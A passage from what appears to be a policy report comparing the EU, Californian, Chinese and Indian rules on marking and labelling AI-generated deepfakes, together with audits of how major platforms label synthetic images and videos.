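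Sekwenz argues that "real" and "fake" are too crude as categories for material like beauty filters and extended backgrounds. She also worries about responsibility shifting to audiences. The DSA encourages tools that let users indicate synthetic content, but users may not recognise it, or may falsely call a genuine video a deepfake. These tools seem to play a small part so far. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, platforms attributed about 98% of decisions tagged "synthetic media" to their own initiative, although the database records only what platforms choose to report under that tag.

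In their work on political deepfakes, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Feltes and Kumkar (2026) doubt whether platforms must remove deepfakes that lack an AI Act label. If platforms have no such duty, an authority could fine the agency for its unlabelled advertisement while TikTok lawfully continued to show it.

*Synthetic Manipulation and Electoral Integrity*, a working paper from Tilburg University, finds that the AI Act does too little to address private creators of deepfakes and that the DSA's focus on illegal content limits its usefulness. The first criticism applies to the lone supporter. The second needs qualifying, because the DSA's provision on prominent markings also covers lawful material. Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high-stakes bet on taming deepfakes* describes labelling, not removal, as the main remedy for a deepfake that deceives people but breaks no other law.

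In *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation*, Förster, Deck and colleagues (2025) criticise the lack of industry and enforcement standards for the EU's combination of marking and labelling. The Code of Practice has since supplied some of the missing detail for providers and deployers, but it does little about someone who reposts a file.

### The case for the present split

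The simplest defence is that the Act still covers private content in part. Providers must mark their systems' output no matter who uses them, and the European Commission applies this duty even to deepfakes made for a family Christmas card. If the fan makes a testimonial with a commercial app, the file should therefore carry a mark that Instagram can read. The law places the duty on a few hundred companies that can automate marking, rather than on millions of people who may not know about Article 50.

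The DSA is meant to cover the content once it spreads. Its strictest rules apply to the platforms with the largest audiences, where a deceptive clip can do the most damage. The European Commission presents the AI Act and the DSA as complementary, since the marks that providers add can help large platforms find and label synthetic content.

Defenders can also argue that wider duties would mean more labelling, and therefore more wrong labels. Sekwenz cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information without one. Those warnings were not about AI, so the rates do not carry over to AI labels, but they show how badly a platform can misapply labels at scale. An AI labelling error may reduce the content's reach or damage someone's reputation.

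Extending Article 50 to private users would burden ordinary speech. Someone who animates a photo of a friend as a joke would have to understand the legal definition of a deepfake, and reposters would have to investigate videos they did not make. *Governing Deepfakes* (Yousefi et al.) argues that individuals cannot fulfil the ethical duty of care alone when technology overwhelms their ability to verify what they see. This is a reason to rely on platforms rather than make every reposter responsible.

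A duty on platforms to label every deepfake would conflict with the DSA's ban on general monitoring obligations. A platform liable for each missing label would have to inspect everything its users posted, and would have a strong incentive to label or remove anything doubtful.

### Which gaps remain

These replies are strongest for the fan who makes a clip with a mainstream app and posts it on Instagram. The provider has to mark the file, Instagram asks the fan to declare it, and the DSA gives Instagram a reason to follow up. The replies are weaker for X, which does not require a declaration, and for small platforms, where neither the DSA's strictest rules nor a labelling policy may apply. On those platforms, a private deepfake can circulate without anyone having a duty to label it, and a lone supporter's political clip is probably the most serious example.

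The defence is weakest for the reposter who deliberately removes a label, because that person knows from the label that AI made the clip. Lawmakers could narrow this gap with the least burden on everyone else by banning the knowing removal of labels. Such a ban would not require platforms to monitor all content or honest users to investigate anything, and it would create little risk of wrong labels. It would be difficult to enforce against anonymous accounts, but so are many rules against deception.

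The gap left by open-weight models is harder to close by changing the law. Lawmakers could require model makers to build in watermarks, but a determined user could switch to an older model or try to disable the watermark. The replies about providers and platforms both depend on a mark being present. Without one, the platform has to rely on the uploader's honesty or on its own ability to recognise synthetic video.

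The Act already covers overseas sellers who target the EU, so the main problem is enforcing it against them. Platforms can remove a seller's advertisements without finding the people behind them, so the platforms' cooperation is more useful than another duty on the seller. Some countries have gone further and legally require platforms to look for marks and display labels.

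## Laws that oblige platforms to read and keep marks: California, China and India

California, China and India give platforms duties that Article 50 leaves out. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to read the standard provenance data in a file and show it to users. China already requires platforms to check files for metadata. If a file has none, the platform must still label it when the uploader declares AI use or the platform finds traces of AI use. India requires large platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated and to check their answers.

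### California: generators, platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as SB 942, which covered only providers. AB 853, enacted in October 2025, added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers, and delayed the act's start to 2 August 2026. Late amendments had removed several planned duties for platforms and camera makers, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Two more bills became law on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 rewrote the providers' duties with immediate effect, and AB 2713 revised the platforms' duties before they took effect.

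The original act applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed this threshold, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generator that the public can use in California. Under the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, these providers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. Text needs no mark, and neither does content that the system has only cropped, resized, sharpened or changed in similar small ways. The mark must convey:

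- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the date and time;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Providers must offer a free tool that checks for their marks, or direct users to another company's tool that does.

If a provider learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. The provider does not have to monitor its licensees. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also ended the act's exemption for film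 and television services and kept only the one for video games.

SB 1000 dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. State Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored AB 853, objected that a visible label is the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both positions appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Becker's concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to the notices that platforms must show from January. Until then, the act does not require anyone to show viewers anything.

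The platform duties start on 1 January 2027. They cover social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires them to:

- detect provenance data attached to, or otherwise associated with, the content they distribute;
- show clearly whether the data identifies the content as made or substantially altered by AI, or as captured by a camera, and name the system or device;
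- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download;
- avoid knowingly stripping the data or its digital signature, as far as technically feasible, from content that people upload, view or download.

Unlike Article 50, these laws require platforms to pass the provider's mark on to viewers. In California, TikTok will have to keep the supplement video's metadata in the copy the fan downloads, and Instagram will have to read that metadata when the fan uploads the copy. LinkedIn's practice of serving images without their metadata will be hard to defend under California's law.

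The platform duties apply only to data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body". C2PA and IPTC both seem to qualify, so a platform that looks only for C2PA metadata may have to start reading IPTC's field too. A company's own invisible watermark probably doesn't qualify by itself, although it might if it leads to a C2PA record stored elsewhere. Platforms are therefore least clearly obliged to read invisible watermarks, the marks most likely to survive a screen recording. Becker presented SB 1000 as a way to stop providers from using marks that platforms could ignore. It helps, but its wording for providers is "widely recognized industry standards", which need not come from a standards body.

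AB 853 also places duties on sites that host AI models and on camera makers. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly provide systems that fail to add the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). The rule expressly covers model weights, so it addresses part of the open-weight problem that Article 50 does not cover. From 1 January 2028, camera makers must give users the option of including a hidden mark in what they record, which is meant to help people recognise genuine recordings, not only synthetic ones.

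Officials can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel enforce the act, and private individuals can't sue under it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies whose generators exceeded the original user threshold. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no apparent public detector of their own. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from the company's own generator. SB 1000 may have made compliance easier for the seven without their own detectors, since it explicitly allows third-party tools.

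California may not remain an exception. Washington plans similar requirements from January, and Gonzalez of *Compliance Week* expects Oregon and New York to follow.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing AI developers or deployers to disclose information. The list was due by 11 March 2026, but Commerce had not published it when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado replaced that law before any court ruled.

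In July the FTC proposed the policy statement that the order had requested. The FTC argued that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these federal measures is a statute.

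The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As worded, it seems to leave the marking of images and videos to the states, and one of its sponsors now proposes that more protective state laws should survive in any case.

### China: three levels of certainty

China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

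The generating service must supply the mark, and also the label if the content might confuse or mislead the public. It must also put the label in files that users download or export. A private user's deepfake should therefore have both a mark and a label from the start. Users can ask for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep records for at least six months.

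An accompanying national standard sets out the format. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the height of the text in an image label must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side, and a video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can have a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners are likely to recognise the rhythm, so the spoken notice is much more useful.

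Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and sort AI content by the strength of the evidence:

- **Confirmed:** the metadata says that the content is AI-generated.
- **Possible:** the metadata says nothing, but the uploader declares that it is AI-generated.
- **Suspected:** there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI.

The platform adds a visible notice to content in all three groups. If an uploader declares that content is AI-generated, the platform classes it only as "possible", presumably because it has not verified the declaration. The platform also writes its finding into the file's metadata, along with its own name or code and a reference number, so that the next platform can read it. If the metadata survives, this helps platforms label reposts, but it can also spread one platform's mistake to others.

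The measures require users to declare AI content when they post it. They also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or supplying tools for doing so. Article 50 has no similar ban on knowing removal. Someone who crops "AI-generated" out of the supplement video to deceive people would break the Chinese rules.

The "suspected" category is the weakest part because it depends on software to recognise unmarked AI content. Foreign generators make this harder, since they may write C2PA metadata instead of the field the Chinese standard prescribes.

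Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu took first steps towards compliance by introducing measures such as watermarks, notices and detection tools. Zhipu's chatbot began adding a disclaimer to text that users copied from it. These examples show that large companies responded quickly, but not how much AI content they label correctly.

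### India: declarations that platforms must check

India's Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026 took effect on 20 February, ten days after the electronics ministry issued them. They cover artificially created or altered audio, images and video that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. They do not cover text or routine editing that does not change the meaning.

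Services that let people create such content must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, and they may not let users remove the label or the metadata. The October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules dropped this requirement.

Social media services with at least five million registered users in India must also ask users at upload whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the content if either the answer or the check confirms that it is. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

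The rules therefore cover the private user and the reposter, whom Article 50 leaves out. They also require large platforms in India to ask users whether content is AI-generated, while X's general policy lets users choose whether to disclose it. But a fan who doesn't know that a file is AI-generated and a seller who lies about it will both answer "no", so the platform must rely on its detection software if the file is unmarked. The rules require appropriate technical measures but don't set an acceptable error rate, and little is publicly known about how well the platforms' checks work.

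### Gaps that remain

| | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with no mark and no declaration | Platform need not look further | "Suspected" label if the platform finds traces of AI | Platform must check the user's answer |
| User who knows the file is synthetic | No duty to declare | Must declare it | Must answer when a large platform asks |
| Person who removes a label | No ban in the act | Malicious removal banned | Generating services may not enable removal |
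| Small platforms | Exempt up to two million monthly users | No size exemption | No duty to ask or verify below five million registered users |
| Private messaging | Covers large services that let users reach more than 100 people at once | Not specifically addressed | Wording refers to displaying, uploading or publishing |

California's definition could include a large messaging app because of its group features. The app's duties for encrypted messages it cannot read are less clear. The app could check metadata on the user's device, but the act does not explicitly require this.

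### Objections to platform duties

Supporters of direct duties argue that platforms have had enough time to act voluntarily. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that the outlet's tests of platform labelling confirmed that voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has an interest in defending the act, but platforms did label synthetic content inconsistently after promising to label it.

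**Cost.** TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that SB 1000 would make providers police their customers. It also wanted an exemption for business uses, where the provider neither knows nor controls what customers generate. The final text partly answers the first complaint by ruling out any duty to monitor licensees. For large platforms, reading standard metadata is easier than recognising unmarked AI content. Providers can also reuse much of their work across the European and Californian requirements. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by Senator Becker's office, includes a statement by drafters of the EU Code that the two are "aligned". The cost objection is stronger for a hobbyist who publishes a small image generator, since SB 1000 removed the threshold that would have exempted it.

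**Compelled speech.** A company could argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to publish statements it would rather not make. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test of this argument. The case concerns a different state law, under which developers must publish summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November 2026 to block enforcement against it, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

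The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in that case that courts should be less strict when reviewing laws that require accurate information about commercial products. This argument fits provenance notices fairly well, because the name of the tool that made an image is a matter of fact. It would fit a duty to label content as "suspected" less well, because the platform would have to publish its own uncertain judgment. Courts have blocked a California law that required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, but that law required more judgment from platforms than the AI Transparency Act does.

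Platforms can end up labeling genuine content as AI-generated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that someone can run a genuine picture through an AI generator and get back a nearly identical picture with a watermark. A platform that displayed the mark would cast doubt on a real event. In China and India, errors by detection software can also lead to false labels, and platforms in India have a reason to label doubtful cases because they risk losing their legal protection. China's categories let a platform express uncertainty, which a plain "AI-generated" label does not.

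A unique identifier in every file could help authorities trace who made it. California limits this risk by not requiring platforms to show data that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. Its checking tools may not reveal someone's personal information without their consent. China's hidden labels identify the service and give the content a reference number, which could lead investigators to a user through the service's own records. Tracing users this way is useful against fraud but dangerous for someone who makes a satirical video about an official.

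Marks can also reveal personal information without naming anyone. Disability Rights California warned that marks could label the own words of people who speak through AI voices as synthetic and reveal their disability. The legislature exempted assistive systems until 2029. After that, the mark must indicate whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. This would distinguish such a voice from an ordinary AI voice but could itself reveal the disability.

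## How often platforms label AI content in practice

Platforms label more AI content than they did in 2025, but they still miss much of it. Researchers have measured labelling in two ways. Some generate files themselves, upload them and check whether a label appears. They know that every file is synthetic and can look up which marks it had, but their test posts may not resemble what people usually share. Others collect posts already circulating, decide which are AI-generated and count the labels. These samples are closer to what users see, but the researchers have to recognise AI content by eye, so they probably overlook the most convincing fakes.

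### Test uploads in 2025 and early 2026

In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, often failed to label content from their own generators. Such content should be the easiest to label, because one company controls both the marking and the labelling. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve over time.

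Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 67% each. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Indicator found that whether content was labelled depended on how it was made, where it was posted and which device uploaded it.

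An analysis by IPTC explains much of the pattern. The generators all recorded that AI had made the content, but in different places, and each platform checked only some of those places. Meta AI used the ordinary IPTC metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used signed C2PA metadata that followed different versions of the specification.

| Generator and where it recorded AI use | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
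|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI: ordinary IPTC field | Recognised some images | Not recognised | Recognised |
| OpenAI: C2PA metadata | Apparently did not read C2PA | Recognised | Recognised |
| Google: C2PA metadata in a more complex form | Apparently did not read C2PA | Recognised | Not recognised |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%. A platform would get that score if it recognised content from only two of the three generators and each generator supplied about a third of the test files.

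Google's images on Pinterest are the clearest example of labeling that failed even though both companies had taken steps to support it. Google attached C2PA metadata, which Pinterest's software could read, but the software could not interpret the way Google recorded the use of AI. Pinterest also has classifiers that estimate from the image itself whether AI made it, according to a help page quoted by Gao and colleagues. The classifiers evidently did not make up for the metadata problem.

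IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats. The advice is sound, although IPTC has an interest in promoting its own field. If generators had followed it, Instagram could have recognised files from OpenAI and Google, LinkedIn those from Meta, and Pinterest those from Google.

### The September 2026 uploads

Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each of the ten tools for a hyperrealistic picture or video of a person walking down the street. On 21 September 2026, they uploaded the 17 test files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube, which did not accept the images. They used an empty account with standard settings, did not declare that the files were AI-generated, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

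| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is by far the largest change, but the two tests are not directly comparable because Indicator used many files from three tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used one or two files from each of ten. Still, Instagram seems to have started reading C2PA metadata. It apparently ignored this metadata in March, but in September it labelled every file from Grok, Google, OpenAI and Runway, all of which had it.

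Meta's treatment of video seems to have changed too. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, a video on Meta's platforms in March got the standard AI label only if the user declared it or somebody escalated it to Meta's policy team. The Board thought this was inadequate given the amount of AI video in circulation. In September, Instagram added some kind of AI notice to six of the eight test videos, although nobody had declared them.

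The 82% probably overstates how often Instagram's users would spot a notice. In the detailed results, six of the 14 notices have a different symbol, apparently because they appeared only in the post's description. Without those six, Instagram's rate would be 47%. One YouTube notice has the same symbol, and without it YouTube's rate would fall to 50%.

Some of YouTube's results are hard to explain from outside the company. YouTube did not label the OpenAI video, although in March it had labelled everything from OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues made the video in OpenAI's playground for developers, not in its consumer app, which may have made a difference. YouTube did label the Luma video, which had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May, which may have caught the Luma video. If so, it missed the videos from Grok and the Chinese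 video generator Kling.

The samples are so small that a single video changes YouTube's rate by 12.5 percentage points, and all the uploads came from one account over a short time. The tests also couldn't detect labels wrongly applied to genuine content, because every file was synthetic. A platform that put an AI label on everything, including genuine photographs, would have scored 100%.

### Labels on posts already in circulation

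Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what the platforms showed to users. At the end of August 2026, they searched each platform from new accounts and collected 150 posts for each of 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords concerned subjects with systemic risks under the DSA, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and the other five AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After they removed duplicates, older posts and posts with several images or videos, 10,722 posts remained.

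They then randomly sampled 500 for coding by hand, 125 from each platform. On each platform, 100 came from the risk-related keywords and 25 from the AI-related ones.

Three team members coded the posts. They first decided whether the picture or video had been generated or manipulated beyond standard editing, and said yes only if they saw clear signs. They then applied the European Commission's criteria for a deepfake, imagining a viewer with little digital knowledge who watches the post once at normal speed. Finally, they recorded any disclosure inside the picture, such as a watermark. They kept this separate so that a creator's own disclosure would not stop a post from counting as a deepfake.

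All three coders coded the first 50 posts, and two people independently coded each of the rest. These pairs agreed 84% of the time about whether a post was a deepfake. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower on some of the separate criteria, such as whether the content closely resembled a genuine recording (kappa 0.55). The coders settled all their disagreements by discussion, sometimes after searching the internet or looking at the account that posted the content.

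Researchers found 75 deepfakes and thought that generative AI had probably produced 72 of them. They found 43 of the 75 through risk-related keywords, and 14 of those 43 (33%) had a label from the platform's labelling system. The labelling rate was much higher for posts found through AI-related keywords. People who write "madewithai" in a caption are probably more willing to use the platform's label and less likely to remove the marks from a file.

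The 33% figure is a rough estimate. Treating the 43 deepfakes as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 48%. Each platform had only about 11 of these deepfakes on average, so one more label would raise a platform's rate by about nine percentage points, which makes the data too sparse to rank the four platforms reliably.

Rijsbosch and colleagues call the labels on the 14 deepfakes "platform-applied" in the abstract but "platform-based" in the body of the paper. The second term includes labels that creators switched on through the platform's tool, so 33% is an upper limit on the rate at which platforms detected deepfakes by themselves.

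The abstract and body also describe the view counts differently. The abstract gives a median of 160,000 views for deepfakes in risky contexts. In the body, this median covers the 59 deepfakes in the whole sample for which view counts were available, including labelled posts and those found through AI-related keywords. The paper therefore gives no separate figure for views of unlabelled deepfakes about war or politics. The average was 8 million views, so a few posts must have had very large audiences.

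The sample has biases in both directions. The coders missed some AI content, probably including the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had coded as unclear or as showing no signs of manipulation had an AI label, so either the coders had failed to recognise AI content or somebody had labelled genuine content by mistake. The sample also contains only posts that the platforms still hosted and recommended, so it would omit any deepfake that Instagram had already dealt with by removing it or no longer recommending it.

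Watermarks and similar notices inside the picture did little to make up for missing labels. Of the 141 posts in the sample that the team attributed to generative AI or 3D rendering, 31 had a visible notice of this kind, and 25 of those already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption. In 14 of the 31, the notice was only a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner, which many viewers would not recognise as a disclosure.

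For the full set of 10,722 posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues could count labels but did not know how many posts were AI-generated.

| Platform | Posts with a label, risk-related keywords | Posts with a label, AI-related keywords | Labels directly visible | Labels applied by creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | Unknown |
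| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | Unknown |

X's 1% could mean that it had little AI content on these subjects or that it labelled very little of what it had. The upload test makes the second explanation plausible, since X labelled the smallest share of files known to be synthetic. On YouTube, the share of videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026, soon after YouTube introduced its detection system. More AI uploads or more declarations by creators could also have contributed.

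### From creators' labels to platforms' labels

Creators added nearly all the labels found on TikTok in a June 2025 study by the European non-profit AI Forensics. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) covers the top 30 search results for political and general hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. In the first of two collections, 58% of those posts had no label or other disclosure, and in the second, ten days later, 41% had none. TikTok itself had labelled only one video. On Instagram, there were only 13 AI posts, three of them with labels.

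The coders in this study could see the pictures but not the captions, hashtags or labels, so a label could not influence their judgment. They initially disagreed on about 10% of posts, and on about 4% after discussing a first batch. Labels were much rarer on posts that mixed AI imagery with other material. On TikTok, 17% of mixed posts had a disclosure, compared with 53% of posts made entirely with AI. Someone who adds a few seconds of AI footage to a real video may not think of it as AI content, or may hope that nobody notices. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake segments hidden in longer compilation videos.

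AI Forensics then followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produced AI videos, from mid-August to mid-September 2025. In Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, the figures on labelling cover about 25,000 posts:

- 55% had no disclosure;
- 30% had a label applied by the creator;
- 12% had a disclosure in the description, such as the hashtag "#ai";
- 1.4% had a label applied by TikTok.

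Creators made about 97% of the disclosures. TikTok's data contained an internal value of zero for another 293 posts, which Stanusch and colleagues interpret as a sign that TikTok's system had wrongly judged them not to be AI-generated.

By August 2026, creators had applied only 37% of the labels in Rijsbosch and colleagues' TikTok sample, down from 97% in an earlier sample. One sample consists of accounts that post almost nothing but AI content and the other of search results on set subjects, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. TikTok probably reads more marks than it did, and more of the files it receives probably carry them.

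Other studies from 2025 found a similar dependence on creators. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a master's thesis by Kuipers, who looked at videos with AI hashtags and found platform labels on 52% of those on YouTube Shorts and 38% of those on TikTok. Creators had applied most of those labels too. These rates are probably higher than for AI content in general, because the creators had already disclosed AI use in a hashtag.

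### How many generators mark their output

Platforms can only read marks that generators add, and in 2025 most image generators added none. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used systems. Ten came from companies that ran their own models, 30 were apps and websites that ranked high in Google or Apple App Store searches, and ten were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers asked each system for "A PhD student" and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then checked the files, documentation and any available code for marks.

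Of the 50 systems studied, 19 (38%) added machine-readable marks to their images, though five of those marked only some of them. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, and eight used invisible watermarks. Eight of the ten systems from companies with their own models added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. A model maker's marks often did not carry over to products that other firms built on its models. Under Article 50, those firms now have to add the marks themselves.

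Only nine of the 50 systems put a visible notice on the image. The abstract gives 8%, or four systems, apparently because users could remove the notice in the other five by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. All nine put the notice on every image, including the picture of the PhD student, rather than only on deepfakes.

The audit may have missed some watermarks, because Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig had decoders only for Google's watermark and an open-source one, and otherwise relied on what providers disclosed.

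In the September 2026 test, 15 of the 17 files were marked, a much better result than in the 2025 audit. But the files came from some of the best-known tools, while the audit included many obscure apps. Invisible watermarks have spread among large companies. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed them by September 2025. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues also found Google's SynthID watermark in images from OpenAI and Runway.

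Providers have had a commercial reason not to mark their output. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output had a watermark. A company may lose customers if it marks its output and its competitors do not. A duty that applies to all providers reduces this disadvantage, but these audits all took place before the duty covered older generators on 2 December.

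The detectors that providers must offer were also far from ready. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the tools of 13 companies, including the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven of the companies had no apparent public detector. Indicator suggested that these seven were breaking the law, but the EU's grace period for older systems was still running. The number of detectors was growing. Meta and TikTok were among the companies that had introduced them in recent months, according to the association of European public broadcasters (EBU, 2026).

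### Why the label fails to appear

A label can fail to appear because the generator added no mark, the platform did not read the mark, the platform read it but showed no label, or the file had no mark and its creator did not disclose that it was AI-generated. Of the 23 uploads that went unlabeled in the September upload test, only five, all Luma files, had no machine-readable mark. The other 18 had a mark when they reached the platform.

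For popular generators, unread marks now seem to be a bigger problem than missing ones. This may not be true of the many small apps in the 2025 audit, most of which added no mark. At least the provider is clearly responsible when a mark is missing.

Eight of the 18 uploads with a mark but no label were on X. It labelled files with C2PA metadata from four of the tools, but not those from Adobe or from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company. Six of the 18 were files from Kling, which recorded AI use in a field called "AIGC". This seems to be the format that China's national standard prescribes. Of the seven uploads of Kling files, only the video on TikTok got a label.

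Article 50 does not require anyone to fix this, because the provider has already marked the file. California's rules for large platforms may help from January, but it is unclear whether China's format will count under them.

Platforms may have read some of the 18 marks without displaying the information. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Outside observers can't distinguish these cases from ones where the platform ignored the mark. A platform may also show the information where few people will see it, as with the 40% of Instagram labels in the large sample that were not directly visible. Instagram's website showed no AI labels in June 2025 but had begun to show them by August 2026.

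When an AI-generated file has no mark, the platform depends mainly on the creator to disclose it. The mark may be missing even if the generator added one. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving a video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping it. Mantzarlis concluded that platforms seemed to accept a low rate of labelling for content from other companies' tools and to shift responsibility onto users.

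Users do not reliably disclose AI content. Only 10% of the accounts that AI Forensics studied disclosed it consistently, while 30% never did. The rest disclosed it only sometimes, so they must have known how. Most of the accounts that disclosed AI in the description did so near the beginning, where viewers could see it, which suggests that missing disclosures were due more to carelessness than to an attempt to hide AI use. Stanusch and colleagues blame TikTok for not enforcing its rule. Instagram is trying to enforce disclosure with new penalties for undeclared AI content, but they are only a few days old.

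Nobody outside the platforms can tell which of these causes applies to the 29 unlabelled deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through risk-related keywords. Platforms usually strip metadata after upload, so the public copy doesn't show whether the original file had a mark. The DSA gives researchers a right to request data, but the platforms' research interfaces leave out AI labels, so the team had to collect them from the platforms' web pages and apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms give auditors more detailed signals. A record of which marks the platform found at upload would show whether the provider, the platform or the uploader was at fault.

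## Whether marks and labels survive downloading and reposting

Upload tests like the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues follow a file from the generator to its first platform. Many viewers see a later copy, and which marks and labels that copy still carries depends on how someone made it. The share button shows the same post to more people. When someone downloads a file and uploads it again, as the fan does with the supplement video, the second platform receives a file that the first has already processed. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file from what the screen displays.

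Determined people can remove any of these marks and labels, but most reposting involves no such effort. With ordinary handling, this is what one would expect:

| | Share button | Download and new upload | Screenshot or screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Stays with the original file | Usually disappears | Disappears |
| Invisible watermark | Stays | Usually survives compression, but may not survive heavy cropping | Often survives |
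| Visible watermark | Stays | Stays unless someone crops it out | Stays if it is in the frame |
| Platform's own label | Should appear with the post | Disappears, unless the platform writes it into the file | Stays only if the captured area includes it |

### The share button

When someone reposts on X or forwards a reel within Instagram, the app usually shows the original post in another place without creating a new file, so the label should appear there too.

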